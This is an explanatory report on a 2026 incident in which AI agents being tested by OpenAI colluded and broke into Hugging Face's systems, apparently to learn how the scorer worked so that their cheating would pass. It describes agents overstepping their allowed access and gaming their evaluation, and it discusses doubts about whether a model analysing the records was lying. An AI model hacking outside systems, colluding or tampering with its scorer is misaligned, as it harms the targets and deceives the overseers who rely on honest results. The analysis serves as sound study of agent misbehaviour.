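In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test measured how well the agents could exploit software flaws, and some of its tasks were impossible by mistake. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). According to their report, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately shared information with each other, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

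Wijk and colleagues judged that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the automatic system that marked the agents' work. On this reading, the agents broke in more to gather information about the scorer than to steal answers.

They had two kinds of evidence, one of which was the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked. In a summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026) says the most common reason the agents gave for joining was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. Some gave other reasons, such as finding the solution to a particular task or getting access the group could share.

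The other evidence is what the agents already knew. Many were confident that their tasks were impossible, and within hours the group had found a way to produce the required answers without doing the tasks, so further answers would have been worth little to them. But they didn't know whether the scorer would accept an answer obtained by cheating. They believed that it checked for this, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to find out more for the rest of the group.

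The belief was false, because OpenAI's scorer did not make that check. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* adds that, by OpenAI's account, none of this work improved the agents' scores. An information-gathering step can therefore look valuable to an agent but be useless, because the agent has to calculate the step's value from its current beliefs.

The judgement about motive is uncertain for several reasons. The researchers had six days to examine more than a thousand very long records, so they relied heavily on analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes them as saying that they hadn't noticed it lying in its analysis but weren't confident they would have. Wijk told reporters that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and often swayed by the agents' own reasoning, according to The Indian Express'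 *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. OpenAI also set the scope of the inquiry, and almost all the records were from a single week. Finally, the reasons an agent writes down may not be what produced its behaviour.

Other accounts describe the motive differently. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reported in November 2026 that Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents expected to find reference solutions on the platform and went after those. The investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions. If they worked from the actions alone, they couldn't easily have told whether the agents were looking for answers or for clues about the scorer, because both searches would have led to the same files. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the agents' actions a by-product of their attempts to solve the test, which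 is compatible with either motive. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which relays American press reports from October, says the attack was meant to hide cheating. This is close to the judgement of Wijk and colleagues, since the agents wanted to know how the scorer worked so that their cheating would pass.

The incident is weak evidence that agents with different final goals would all seek information. The agents had different tasks, but they were all trying to pass the same test, and one internal OpenAI model accounted for most of the activity. The incident is better evidence that agents may seek information without permission when they expect it to help. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined it. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, and according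 to ITWeb, only a few refused.

The scoring may have encouraged this, according to Financiarul's summary of an analysis by Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors. An agent that couldn't solve a task got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or was caught cheating, so trying to cheat carried no extra penalty. For an agent that cared only about its mark, finding out how to cheat could be worthwhile even with a very small chance of success. The harm to Hugging Face would have counted against the plan only if the agent also cared about that harm.
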